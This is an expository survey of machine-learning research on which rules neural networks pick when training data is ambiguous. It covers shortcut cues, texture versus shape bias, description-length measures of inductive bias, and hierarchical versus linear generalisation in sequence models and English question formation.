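A digit and a truck differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why a network relies on one rather than the other. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) used images of simple shapes on a black background and varied their colour, size, shape and orientation. Each cue had three values. In the training set all four cues changed together, so any one of them predicted the label. One class, for example, might contain only small red squares at a certain angle.

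They then tested the networks on every combination of values and, for each cue, measured how often the answer matched the class that cue indicates. A network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for shape, because colour and shape indicate the same class in a third of all combinations.

A plain feed-forward network and a vision transformer scored almost exactly like this. The third architecture was a ResNet, a type of *convolutional network*, which applies the same small filters all over an image. It also used colour most, but made some use of size, shape and orientation, in decreasing order. Colour came first across ten sets of starting weights. When Scimeca and colleagues removed colour from the competing features, size came first instead.

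They repeated the experiment with photographs of faces in which ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label. All three architectures relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. None of these cues fully accounted for the networks' accuracy on the training combinations, so the networks may also have used an unlabelled feature.

Scimeca and colleagues propose that networks favour colour because more weight settings compute a colour rule. This is the idea behind the prior over functions, but they could not estimate it by counting random draws of weights, because such draws would almost never classify these images correctly. Instead, they trained networks on one cue with unambiguous data, shifted the weights in a random direction, and trained again on the ambiguous set. Networks that started from a colour rule returned to colour even after large shifts. Those that started from size,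 shape or orientation increasingly ended up using colour as the shifts grew. Scimeca and colleagues also traced a path through weight space from a colour network to an orientation network, along which every network fits the training images. Most networks on the path used colour, and the switch to orientation came close to the orientation end.

This evidence is suggestive but indirect, because examining a few neighbourhoods and paths does not measure a volume in a space with so many dimensions. The neighbourhood results also ranked shape ahead of size, while the ResNet relied more on size than on shape.

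Scimeca and colleagues use Kolmogorov complexity to explain why colour rules should be so abundant. As a proxy for it, they take the number of weights in the smallest ResNet that could learn to label the images by a given cue with less than 1% error. Colour took 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while for orientation even 273,000 were not enough. The ResNet prefers the cues in the same order. But the measure is not fully independent of that preference, because it depends on which networks gradient descent can train to use a cue. A cue that is hard to learn by gradient descent would count as complex even if a very short program could compute it.

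### Reliable features and easy ones

Competing features are seldom equally reliable outside such experiments. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separately vary a feature's *predictivity* (how reliably it indicates the label) and its *availability* (how easily a network can extract it from the input).

Each of their examples starts as two numbers, *z*₁ and *z*₂, which tend to be positive in one class and negative in the other. The predictivity of each is the probability that its sign matches the label. The network never sees *z*₁ and *z*₂ themselves, but a list of 100 numbers:

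*x* = *a*₁*z*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*z*₂*w*₂

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are random directions, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are amplification factors. Doubling *a*₁ doubles the first feature's effect on the input without making the feature more reliable. A statistically optimal classifier makes the same decisions at any amplification, because it can undo the rescaling. Hermann and colleagues therefore define *shortcut bias* as the network's reliance on the more available feature minus the optimal classifier's reliance on it.

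When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied mainly on a feature that was less predictive than the other. In one setting, the first feature had a predictivity of 0.85, against 0.9 for the second, but was amplified 64 times as much. The bias in that setting grew as Hermann and colleagues added layers. Linear networks showed relatively little bias, and a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce the bias.

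Hermann and colleagues support this with a theory of very wide two-layer networks, whose training resembles prediction from weighted similarities to the training examples. In a linear network, amplification never makes one feature more influential than the other. In a ReLU network, the more influential feature is the one with the larger *aμ*, where *a* is the feature's amplification and *μ* is the distance of the class averages from zero along that feature. A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to *μ* = 1.28, and 0.85 corresponds to *μ* = 1.04. Taken at face value, the formula implies that the less reliable feature has more influence once its amplification exceeds 1.28/1.04, or about 1.24, times that of the other. However, the formula predicts only which feature has more influence, not how much more. The derivation relies on several approximations, and the difference between the features first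 appears in a ninth derivative, so it could be tiny near the threshold.

In images, a feature can be more available because it is larger. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square, encoded one of the two features in each shape's colour, and made the circle larger. A ResNet relied more on the circle's colour even when it predicted the label less reliably than the square's. This may be why image classifiers often use backgrounds, which tend to fill more of the picture than the object does. In one set of photographs, of land birds and water birds against land or water, the type of bird matched the label 99% of the time. As Hermann and colleagues made the background more reliable, the networks' accuracy on birds in the wrong habitat fell much further than an optimal classifier's would. Removing patches of the background, or its colour, restored some of that accuracy.

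The experimenters set predictivity and availability independently here, but the two may not be fully independent in a trained network. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures the availability of a misleading feature from the network and finds that it rises with the feature's correlation with the label.

*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) also shows that a classifier's reliance on a feature depends strongly on how well that feature predicts the label, even when the features themselves stay the same. The study varied how often the texture of a training image matched its class, then tested classifiers on images where the two conflicted. With four classes, accuracy on the conflicting images was 81.4% when the texture had matched 25% of the time, which is chance, and 2.6% when it had always matched. In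 a similar test with ten digits, accuracy was 55.1% when the texture had matched at chance, 37.5% when it had matched 75% of the time, and 0.5% when it had always matched. Most of that drop came between 75% and 100%, so occasional exceptions in the training data seem to matter a great deal.

The size of the training set also matters, at least when the easy feature is imperfect. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) reports that the feature a network mainly relies on can change as the training set grows. In its theory, a learner should use a simple but noisy colour cue while there are few examples, and should abandon a noisier cue sooner.

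### Shape against texture

ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, is unintentionally ambiguous. For example, an elephant can be identified by its outline or by its wrinkled skin. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated shape from texture with style transfer, which repaints one picture in the texture of another. They made 1,280 images, such as a cat with elephant skin, and showed them to people and to networks trained on ImageNet. They measured *shape bias*, the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture.

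People scored 95.9%. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, scored 22.1%, and three other networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%.

Texture predicts the label of many ImageNet photographs. A network given only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show most outlines, still ranked the right category among its top five for 70% of the photographs. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The same patch-based network fell to 10% on these images. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81%, so its architecture does not prevent it from using shape.

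Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that much milder changes can have a similar effect. They altered the *augmentation*, the random cropping and distortion of images during training, and added the changes one after another:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% |
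| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| + crops that keep at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| + distortions applied more often | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| + three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Changing how the images were cropped reduced texture bias more than any other single change. Standard training may crop a photograph to as little as 8% of its area, which destroys the outline of a large object but leaves its texture intact. Changes to the architecture and training objective had smaller effects. In a separate test on large letters made up of small copies of another letter, ResNet-50 and the older AlexNet learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith conclude that texture bias comes mainly from the images used in training. Removing the bias lowered accuracy by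 5.5 percentage points on ImageNet, where texture is useful.

#### What the cue-conflict score measures

Several recent papers question the test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that texture has an advantage in Geirhos's images because it covers the background as well as the object. People also chose their answers by clicking on silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) finds that masking the background texture is enough to change the networks' scores.

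Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how often a network recognises either shapes or textures. A network that identifies 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has the same shape bias as one that identifies 80% and 20%. This matters less for the augmentation results, because the share of images that ResNet-50 classified by their correct shape rose from 11.7% to 38.3%.

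Burgert and colleagues remove one kind of information from ordinary photographs and measure how much of its original accuracy a network keeps, which avoids the need for images whose features conflict. A smoothing filter removes texture. Cutting the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces destroys the overall shape, and a 6-by-6 grid destroys the shape of the parts as well.

| Accuracy kept | Texture smoothed | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle |
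|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 92.5% | 94.9% | 64.7% |
| Vision transformer | 92.1% | 93.0% | 63.6% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that older convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and that better training reduces this dependence. However, the columns are not quite comparable. By the paper's own measures, a filter with nearly the same settings left about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Part of the gap between 79.5% and 27.6% could therefore arise because less of the texture was removed than of the shape. Comparisons within each column are more reliable, and in those CLIP comes closest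 to people.

Kim and colleagues built new test images that show shape and texture separately, using categories that are easy to recognise by one or the other. On these images, ResNet-50 had practically no texture preference (0.49, compared with 0.77 on the old images). The new test also measures something different, because a network that recognises both cues equally well on their own might still follow texture when they clash. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) likewise distinguishes which cue dominates in a conflict from how much ordinary recognition depends on each. Conflict is the relevant case for studying how networks choose between rules that fit the same data. The 2018 result still supports a narrower claim than its title, that standard networks usually follow texture on images that favour it.

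Current vision models lean more towards shape. Kim and colleagues find a shape preference in every version they tested of OpenCLIP, which learns from captioned images, and DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled images. For models that answer questions about pictures, *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) finds that neutral prompts often give about the same results as prompts that ask about shape, and that asking about texture shifts the answers towards texture to a limited extent.

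The training images still have a large effect on which feature a network uses. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) obtains shape-based networks by changing the images over the course of training to imitate human visual development. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 architecture from scratch on images from other fields, and it relied more on colour in medical images and more on texture in aerial and satellite images.

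### By rule or by resemblance

Knowing which feature a network favours does not settle whether it uses that feature by rule or by resemblance to the examples it has seen. With the red square as the test item, the full set of training conditions that Dasgupta and colleagues use to separate the two is:

| Condition | Training examples | Colour rule says | Resemblance says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Red circles A, blue squares B | A | Tie |
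| Zero-shot | Red circles A, blue circles B | A | A |
| Partial exposure | Red circles A, blue circles B, blue squares B | A | Tie |

The last column counts the features that a red square shares with each class. In the zero-shot condition, the red square shares its colour with the A examples and nothing with the B examples. The blue squares added under partial exposure share its shape, so it resembles both classes equally, as in the cue-conflict condition.

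The measure of resemblance is therefore zero-shot accuracy minus partial-exposure accuracy. This difference is zero for a learner that follows the colour rule.

Dasgupta and colleagues tried this on film reviews, using a small network that reads text word by word. The sentiment of the review corresponded to colour, and the presence of the word "film" to shape. In the cue-conflict condition the network got the sentiment right only 19.7% of the time, so it mostly relied on the word. In the zero-shot condition it reached 84%, although it had never seen a review containing "film" in training. Partial exposure lowered this to 30.1%, a drop of about 54 percentage points, even though the extra reviews fitted the rule that the network could already have learned from the others.

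Photographs of celebrities gave a similar result. Across six pairs of attributes, ResNets did worse, or at least no better, after partial exposure. This was partly because one attribute was easier to learn than the other, but the effect remained after Dasgupta and colleagues allowed for that. A network that learned to recognise men without seeing any blond people classified 75.1% of blond men correctly, but adding blond women to the training data reduced this to 60.2%.

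Under partial exposure, squares appear only in class B, and this misleading correlation could explain the drop in accuracy. Dasgupta and colleagues respond that other mixtures of examples with the same correlation, 0.58, do not cause the same drop. But when the classes are equal in size, partial exposure is the only mixture that reaches this correlation without any red squares. Every alternative therefore includes some red squares, which are the combination being tested. The drop is real, but the control does not rule out the correlation as a contributing cause.

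Networks can nevertheless learn rules that they could not learn from similarity alone. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) trains small transformers on a row of cells in which the next value of each cell is the parity of its neighbourhood. The paper proves that several standard methods based on similarity must get the held-out cases wrong, but the transformers learned the rule. Similarity leads to errors in that task but works as well as a rule in the zero-shot condition, so even a network that can learn a rule may not need one there.

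## Symbol sequences, and description length as a measure of bias

In the image experiments, the competing rules mostly relied on different properties of the input. With strings of symbols, the rules can be procedures, such as counting, doubling or finding the middle symbol, and one training example can fit several of them. If *f*(3) = 6, then *f*(4) could be 6, 7 or 8, depending on whether *f* always gives 6, adds 3 or doubles its input. Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What They Do When in Doubt*, built four tasks from puzzles like this for networks that turn one string into another.

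### Four tasks with very little training data

| Task | Training data | Test input | Rival outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count or memorise | 10 a's → 10 b's | 12 a's | Count: 12 b's. Memorise: 10 b's |
| Add or multiply | 10 a's → 20 b's | 12 a's | Add 10: 22 b's. Double: 24 b's. Memorise: 20 b's |
| Hierarchical or linear | aaaabaaaa → b, and three similar examples | aabaa | Middle symbol: b. Fifth symbol: a |
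| Compose or memorise | x → X, y → Y, thrice x → XXX | thrice y | Compose: YYY. Memorise: Y |

The first two tasks have a single training example, whose length Kharitonov and Chaabouni varied. In the third, all four training strings have nine symbols, so the middle symbol is also the fifth. The rule that picks the middle symbol counts as hierarchical because the string can be read as nested, with matching outer symbols enclosing an inner string. In the fourth task, the network sees 40 symbols on their own and also sees 6, 24 or 36 of them after "thrice". The test uses "thrice" with the remaining symbols.

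Kharitonov and Chaabouni compared three architectures. An *LSTM* reads a string one symbol at a time and updates an internal memory. A convolutional network here slides its filters along the string instead of across an image. A transformer uses *attention*, which lets each position draw on information from all the others. They also tested an LSTM with attention, and trained each type of network with 100 seeds.

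### Sending the labels to Bob

The first measure is the share of runs that follow a rule exactly on every test input. This is easy to interpret, but a run with one mistake counts the same as a run that never follows the rule. If no run follows either candidate rule exactly, both score zero and the measure cannot rank them.

The second measure is *description length*, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels with the help of the learner. Suppose Alice knows all the inputs and outputs, while Bob knows only the inputs. Both have identical copies of an untrained network and have agreed on the seed and the training procedure. Alice first sends the outputs for the training examples, and both train their copies on them. She then sends the next output in a code based on the network's predictions, in which an output with predicted probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits. Bob has the same network,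 so he can decode the message. Both add the new example to their data, retrain, and go on to the next one. The total length is

*L* = *c* + Σ −log₂ *p*ₜ₋₁(*y*ₜ | *x*ₜ)

where *y*ₜ is the output sent at step *t*, *x*ₜ is its input, and *p*ₜ₋₁ is the prediction of the network trained on everything sent before. The constant *c* is the cost of the first message. It is the same for every candidate rule, since the rules agree on the training examples, so Kharitonov and Chaabouni subtract it. This method is called *online* or *prequential* coding. Alice never has to send the network's weights, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out, because Bob reconstructs them by training.

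To compare two rules, one labels the test inputs by each rule in turn and computes both code lengths. Here is an example with made-up probabilities, for a network that has seen only 3 a's → 3 b's:

| Input | Counting label | Probability | Bits | Memorising label | Probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 a's | 2 b's | 1/16 | 4 | 3 b's | 1/2 | 1 |
| 4 a's | 4 b's | 1/4 | 2 | 3 b's | 3/4 | 0.42 |
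| 5 a's | 5 b's | 1/2 | 1 | 3 b's | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| **Total** | | | **7** | | | **1.61** |

The memorising labels have the shorter code, so this network is biased towards memorising. Labels that fit a learner's bias take few bits to encode because the learner already gives them a high probability. But the counting labels also take fewer bits from row to row, because the network retrains on each one. Description length therefore combines how strongly the network favours a rule after the original training with how quickly it learns the rule from further examples.

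Code length is linked to the prior over functions. The probabilities in the counting column multiply to 1/128 and those in the memorising column to 21/64, and the code length is −log₂ of the product. If the learner were exactly Bayesian and the test set covered every unseen input, the product would be the posterior probability *P*(*f* | *S*) of the rule. A network that retrains at each step is not an exact Bayesian learner, but the code length can still be computed for networks far too large for *P*(*f*) to be estimated by random draws.

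### Which architecture followed which rule

The table gives the most common of the candidate rules and the share of runs that followed it exactly, for the longest training examples in the first two tasks and for 36 "thrice" examples in the last:

| Task | LSTM | LSTM with attention | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count or memorise | Count, 100% | Count, 99% | Memorise, 98% | Memorise, 97% |
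| Add or multiply | Multiply, 94% | Multiply, 98% | Memorise, 100% | Memorise, 100% |
| Hierarchical or linear | Hierarchical, 5% | Hierarchical, 30% | Linear, 100% | Hierarchical, 69% |
| Compose or memorise | Neither | Neither | Compose, 75% | Memorise, 82% |

An LSTM trained on a single example, in which 40 a's became 40 b's, could count correctly for strings of 30 to 50 a's. Wilson and Frank (2023) explain in *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder* that the values in an LSTM's memory can grow without limit, which gives it a natural way to count.

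The LSTM's rule depended on the length of the training example. Without attention, 95% of runs trained on 10 a's becoming 20 b's (10 → 20) added 10 to the input length, but 94% of those trained on 20 → 40 doubled it. The pattern was similar when the training output was three times as long as the input. After training on 5 → 15, about half the runs added 10 to the input length. After 10 → 30, 92% doubled the length and added 10, and after 20 → 60, 78% tripled it. Kharitonov and Chaabouni suggest that LSTMs multiply instead of adding when the number to add is large.

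Description length helps measure bias when few runs follow any rule perfectly. Only 5% of LSTMs without attention followed the hierarchical rule perfectly, but the hierarchical labels took 31 nats on average to describe, compared with 62 for the linear ones. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) With only six "thrice" examples, no run of any architecture followed either rule exactly, yet the memorising labels took far fewer nats to describe for every architecture.

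Kharitonov and Chaabouni also varied the number of layers and the sizes of the networks' internal representations, and found that the preferred rule switched in only 3 of 136 settings. In one of these, transformers on the "thrice" task gave the composing labels a shorter description length than the memorising ones when each symbol's internal representation had 256 numbers instead of 16. *Dropout*, which switches off random units during training, mattered more for LSTMs. The main experiments used a high dropout rate, and without any dropout the LSTMs no longer favoured counting. The bias towards counting from one example therefore depends on both the architecture and this training method.

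An experiment with more data also found that LSTMs extend rules to longer strings more readily than transformers. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) trained both on 15 tasks, using strings of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on longer ones. Among runs that fitted the training lengths, 12 of 19 LSTM runs extended the rule to longer strings, compared with none of the 19 transformer runs.

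#### Predicting when a network changes feature

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* uses online coding to predict how large a training set must be before a network changes feature. It assigns each rule a total cost:

total bits = bits to learn the rule + *N* × bits per label once learned

Here *N* is the number of training examples. To estimate the first term, the study trains networks on data in which only one feature is informative. It then takes the online code length and subtracts the bits that the fully trained network would need for the same labels. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls this difference the *regret*. A rule is simple in this sense if a network can learn it from few examples.

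Suppose a colour rule takes 100 bits to learn plus 0.5 bits per label, while a shape rule takes 500 bits to learn plus 0.1 bits per label. The colour rule takes fewer bits in total below 1,000 examples, and the shape rule takes fewer above that. The study calculated such switching points for coloured handwritten digits and compared them with the points where trained networks switched features. The two correlated at 0.976, although the networks switched gradually.

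More data sometimes led networks away from the more dependable feature. Every image also carried one of many small watermarks. In one version of the task, the watermarks predicted the training labels better than the digits did but took many examples to learn. Networks relied on the digits when the training set was of intermediate size and on the watermarks when it was large.

### A third rule in the hierarchical task

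The 69% result suggested that transformers favour hierarchical structure, a bias that some linguists think guides how children learn grammar. But Wilson and Frank noticed that a counting rule, which outputs the symbol that occurs least often, also fits all four training strings. In every test string that Kharitonov and Chaabouni used, the rarest symbol was in the middle, so the counting rule always gave the same answer as the hierarchical one.

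Wilson and Frank added strings with the odd symbol in other positions:

| Test string | Hierarchical (middle) | Linear (fifth) | Counting (rarest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| aabaa | b | a | b |
| abaaa | a | a | b |

With three rules and only two possible outputs, at least two rules must agree on any given string, so identifying the rule takes several strings.

They trained 100 networks of each type with the original settings. On the new test set, 79% of transformers followed the counting rule exactly, and none followed the hierarchical rule. Convolutional networks still followed the linear rule in 84% of runs. No LSTM followed any of the three rules exactly, but where the hierarchical and linear rules disagreed, the typical LSTM gave the hierarchical answer at least three-quarters of the time.

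Four training strings are very little evidence of nested structure, so Wilson and Frank generated 40 mirror-image strings of 3 to 11 symbols. The varying lengths ruled out a rule based on a fixed position, and they kept the middle symbol the rarest in every string that contained both symbols. Every transformer trained on these strings followed the counting rule. In a second version, shorter strings were more frequent, as they would be if each further layer of nesting were added with probability one half. LSTMs and convolutional networks now tended towards the hierarchical answer, though none gave it consistently, while 95% of transformers still followed the counting rule.

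Finally, they marked the nesting with brackets, so that *babab* became *[b[a[b]a]b]*. This made most convolutional networks choose the middle symbol, but these networks may only have detected a symbol with a bracket on either side. Transformers were still biased towards counting, although fewer followed the counting rule exactly (70% with the first set of strings and 18% with the second). Large language models clearly learn hierarchical patterns, so this result describes what transformers learn from these small datasets rather than what they are able to learn.

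### A shrinking test set in the composition task

Wilson and Frank also found a confound in the "thrice" task. The original test used whichever of the 40 symbols had not appeared after "thrice" in training, so it had 34 items after 6 such training examples but only 4 after 36. A network that got each item right independently with probability 0.9 would get all 4 right 66% of the time and all 34 right 3% of the time. Perfect agreement would therefore become more common with more training examples even if the network's bias stayed the same.

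They increased the number of symbols to 100 and tested every network on the same items, taken from the second half of the list. Consistent behaviour almost disappeared. Only 3 of 300 convolutional networks followed any one pattern throughout, only one of them by composing, and no other network was consistent. However, the new design also reduced the largest share of symbols seen with "thrice" from 90% to 36%, which could make composing harder to learn. The 75% figure was therefore sensitive to the experimental design, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it was due to the small test set.

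Many answers fitted neither original candidate. Wilson and Frank sorted them into 22 patterns, where A is the correct symbol for the input and B is some other symbol. Convolutional networks increasingly gave AAA as the number of "thrice" examples grew. LSTMs often gave BBB or ABB, and transformers often gave BBB. The wrong symbols were nearly always ones that had appeared after "thrice" in training. The networks had apparently learned that "thrice" calls for three symbols, and which symbols tend to come in threes, but not that the output should repeat the symbol in the input.

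Networks of the same types did compose when the training data were more varied. Wilson and Frank used SCAN, a set of simple commands, such as "jump twice", with step-by-step translations. When "jump" had appeared only on its own in training, only convolutional networks could combine it with other words, and they did so rarely. When it had appeared with other modifiers, but never with "twice" or "thrice", all four types of network handled most of the new combinations. They did worse on "jump twice" than on longer commands such as "jump opposite right twice", perhaps because "jump" and "twice" had never appeared next to each other in training. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, transformers also worked out the result of applying two operators that had never appeared together in training.

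### Rules that nobody put on the list

A test of this kind ranks only the rules the experimenter thought of. Description length has the same limitation, because someone has to supply the labels for each candidate rule. Still, the transformers encoded hierarchical labels more compactly than linear ones, and Wilson and Frank's results broadly agree with the original ranking of composing and memorising. But a shorter code for a rule does not show that a network follows it. In the counting task with 10 a's, LSTMs without attention had a description length of 49 nats for memorising and 88 for counting, and none of them followed either rule exactly.

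One remedy is to compare networks with one another as well as with the candidate rules. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Every positive training example was properly nested, like (()), and every negative one had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A network could therefore classify the training examples correctly by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. To distinguish between these rules, the researchers tested the networks on strings like ))((, which have equal counts but are not properly nested.

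When Li and colleagues grouped the networks by their answers, they found an unexpected third cluster of 18 networks that accepted a test string if it began with an opening parenthesis and rejected it otherwise. That rule doesn't fit the training data, since it misclassifies about half of the negative examples. Yet these networks classified at least 99% of ordinary strings correctly, so they must have used something else on those. Li and colleagues suspect that the first-symbol rule is left over from early training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on the kinds of strings they were trained on. A network's behaviour on new inputs therefore need not match any single rule that fits its training data.

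All 18 networks had one layer and no weight decay. With weight decay, every one-layer network compared the counts. Two-layer networks tended towards nesting, while three-layer networks varied widely. Weight decay pushed two-layer networks further towards nesting but three-layer networks towards counting, which is hard to reconcile with one of these rules being simpler for transformers in general. Changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data sometimes changed accuracy on the test strings by more than 90 percentage points. LSTMs trained on the same task all leaned towards nesting.

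Li and colleagues could often predict which rule a network would follow without using the test strings. In some networks, part of the attention mechanism detected closing parentheses that came too early. Among networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with this component leaned towards nesting on the test, though about a third of the networks that leaned towards nesting lacked it. Removing the attention patterns made some networks with the component follow the nesting rule more closely, so a component can be a reliable sign of a rule without helping to carry it out.

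### When a prompt has already broken one rule

In the tasks so far, different rules could explain the same labels. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, instead trained networks on strings that obey two rules at once. In one artificial language, every string has equal numbers of a's and b's, and all the a's come first, as in *aaabbb*. The network learns to predict the next symbol, and is then tested on completing the start of a string. The prompt *bbaab* already breaks the order rule, but adding one *a* would still make the numbers equal. Mészáros and colleagues use the term *rule extrapolation* for cases where a network follows the rule that can still be satisfied. The training data do not determine what the network should do here, because no training string breaks either rule.

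They tested six languages. The table shows how often completed strings kept the remaining rule, averaged over five seeds. "Chance" means choosing every symbol at random. Mamba is a newer architecture that carries a running state along the string, as an LSTM does, and xLSTM extends the LSTM.

| Rule still possible | Rule broken by the prompt | Chance | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
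| Even number of a's | Starts with b | 50% | 86% | 68% | 59% | 45% |
| Even number of a's | b's before a's | 50% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 7% |
| Equal a's and b's | a's before b's | 15% | 38% | 44% | 30% | 66% |
| Square brackets paired and nested | Parentheses paired and nested | 13% | 54% | 69% | 64% | 98% |
| Equal a's, b's and c's | a's, then b's, then c's | 0.3% | 7% | 12% | 10% | 19% |
| Square brackets paired | Parentheses paired | 13% | 100% | 77% | 68% | 98% |

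Transformers did best on three of the last four languages and were close behind the LSTM on the other. They did worst on the first two, which depend on parity, but there they also failed on ordinary prompts, keeping the rule only 39% and 16% of the time. Because they had not learned the parity rule, their low scores are weak evidence of how they apply a learned rule after another one breaks. In the third and fifth languages, all four architectures were perfect on ordinary prompts, so the differences between architectures there reflect how they extrapolate.

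The scoring can be misleading. Mészáros and colleagues also checked whether the added symbols were in the right order among themselves. In the language of equal a's and b's, a linear model scored 100% on this check because it ended every string immediately, and an empty completion has no symbols to put in the wrong order.

The transformer learned the two rules of that language one after the other. Early in training it gave most of the probability to strings with the a's first, and only later to strings that also had equal numbers of each symbol. Mészáros and colleagues attribute this to a preference for low Kolmogorov complexity, since strings that follow only the order rule are easier to generate. They also adapt Solomonoff induction into an ideal learner that can complete such impossible prompts. The order in which one network learned two rules is limited evidence that networks approximate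 this learner.

The ranking of architectures also depends on how one chooses the next symbol from the network's predictions. The figures in the table come from always choosing the most probable symbol. When Mészáros and colleagues instead sampled each symbol from the predicted probabilities, the LSTM appeared to do best overall. That comparison did not include the xLSTM or the last language.

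## English questions, where word order and sentence structure agree

English yes-or-no questions raise the same choice between position and nesting as some of the artificial strings. To turn "my walrus does move" into a question, a speaker moves the auxiliary (helping verb) "does" to the front, giving "does my walrus move?" A rule that moves the first auxiliary in the sentence and a rule that moves the auxiliary of the main clause both describe this step. The two rules give different questions only when a relative clause with its own auxiliary comes before the main verb.

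| Statement | Main-clause rule | First-auxiliary rule |
|---|---|---|
| My walrus does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? |
| My walrus who doesn't sing does move. | Does my walrus who doesn't sing move? | Doesn't my walrus who sing does move? |

The first-auxiliary rule is *linear* because it depends only on word order, while the main-clause rule is *hierarchical* because it depends on how words group into phrases. "My walrus who doesn't sing" is one phrase, the subject, so the main-clause rule skips any auxiliary inside it. English follows the hierarchical rule. A training set of questions like the one in the first row is ambiguous between the two rules, and sentences like the one in the second row test which rule a network has learned.

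### The poverty of the stimulus

From the 1960s on, the linguist Noam Chomsky used such questions to argue that people are born with a bias towards hierarchical rules. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set out the argument step by step. For questions, it runs:

1. A child has to find the right rule among many possible ones.
2. The sentences a child hears are finite and noisy, and nearly all of them fit some wrong rules too.
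3. Children still reliably arrive at the right rule.
4. It is not obvious how a general-purpose learner could pick out the right rule from this evidence.
5. Children must therefore have biases specific to language that guide them to it.

The second step depends on how rare the decisive sentences are. An earlier estimate was that they make up under 0.1% of the sentences in speech to children, while Yang and colleagues found 0.22% in a corpus of speech and simple writing. Some linguists deny that children lack such evidence. The third step has experimental support, since children from about four and a half consistently apply the hierarchical rule.

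Most of the debate is about the last two steps. Every learner needs some bias, so the dispute is over whether this one must be specific to language. *Nativists* believe it must, while *empiricists* believe general abilities, such as tracking statistical patterns, are enough. If a network without built-in grammar learned the hierarchical rule from ambiguous data resembling a child's, that would support the empiricists.

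### Nine recurrent networks and a tree

In *Does Syntax Need to Grow on Trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained networks from scratch on sentences generated by a small grammar with 68 words. A marker after each statement indicated whether the network should copy it or turn it into a question. Some of the statements to be copied had a relative clause in the subject, but none of those to be turned into questions did.

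The networks read a statement and then wrote the output, both one word at a time. McCoy and colleagues combined three types of recurrent unit (a simple one, the LSTM and the related GRU) with three attention settings, and trained each combination with 100 seeds. They scored only the first word of each test question because the networks rarely produced the whole question that either rule predicts.

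One combination failed to learn the ordinary task. Six of the other eight more often followed the first-auxiliary rule. The two exceptions were a GRU with position-based attention and a simple network with content-based attention. Swapping the type of attention reversed the result in both. The random seed also had a large effect. In the simple network with content-based attention, the share of first words that fitted the hierarchical rule ranged from 17% to 90% across seeds.

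Part of the difference between LSTMs and GRUs seems to come from the LSTM's ability to count, which helps it keep track of word positions. When McCoy and colleagues limited the values in the LSTM's memory, the LSTM chose the main auxiliary more often. When they removed the GRU's built-in limit, the GRU chose it less often.

A second task tested whether any of these networks had a general preference for hierarchy. The network had to put "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. The hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject ("swims"), and the linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun ("swim"). All nine combinations overwhelmingly followed the linear rule, including the two that had preferred the main auxiliary.

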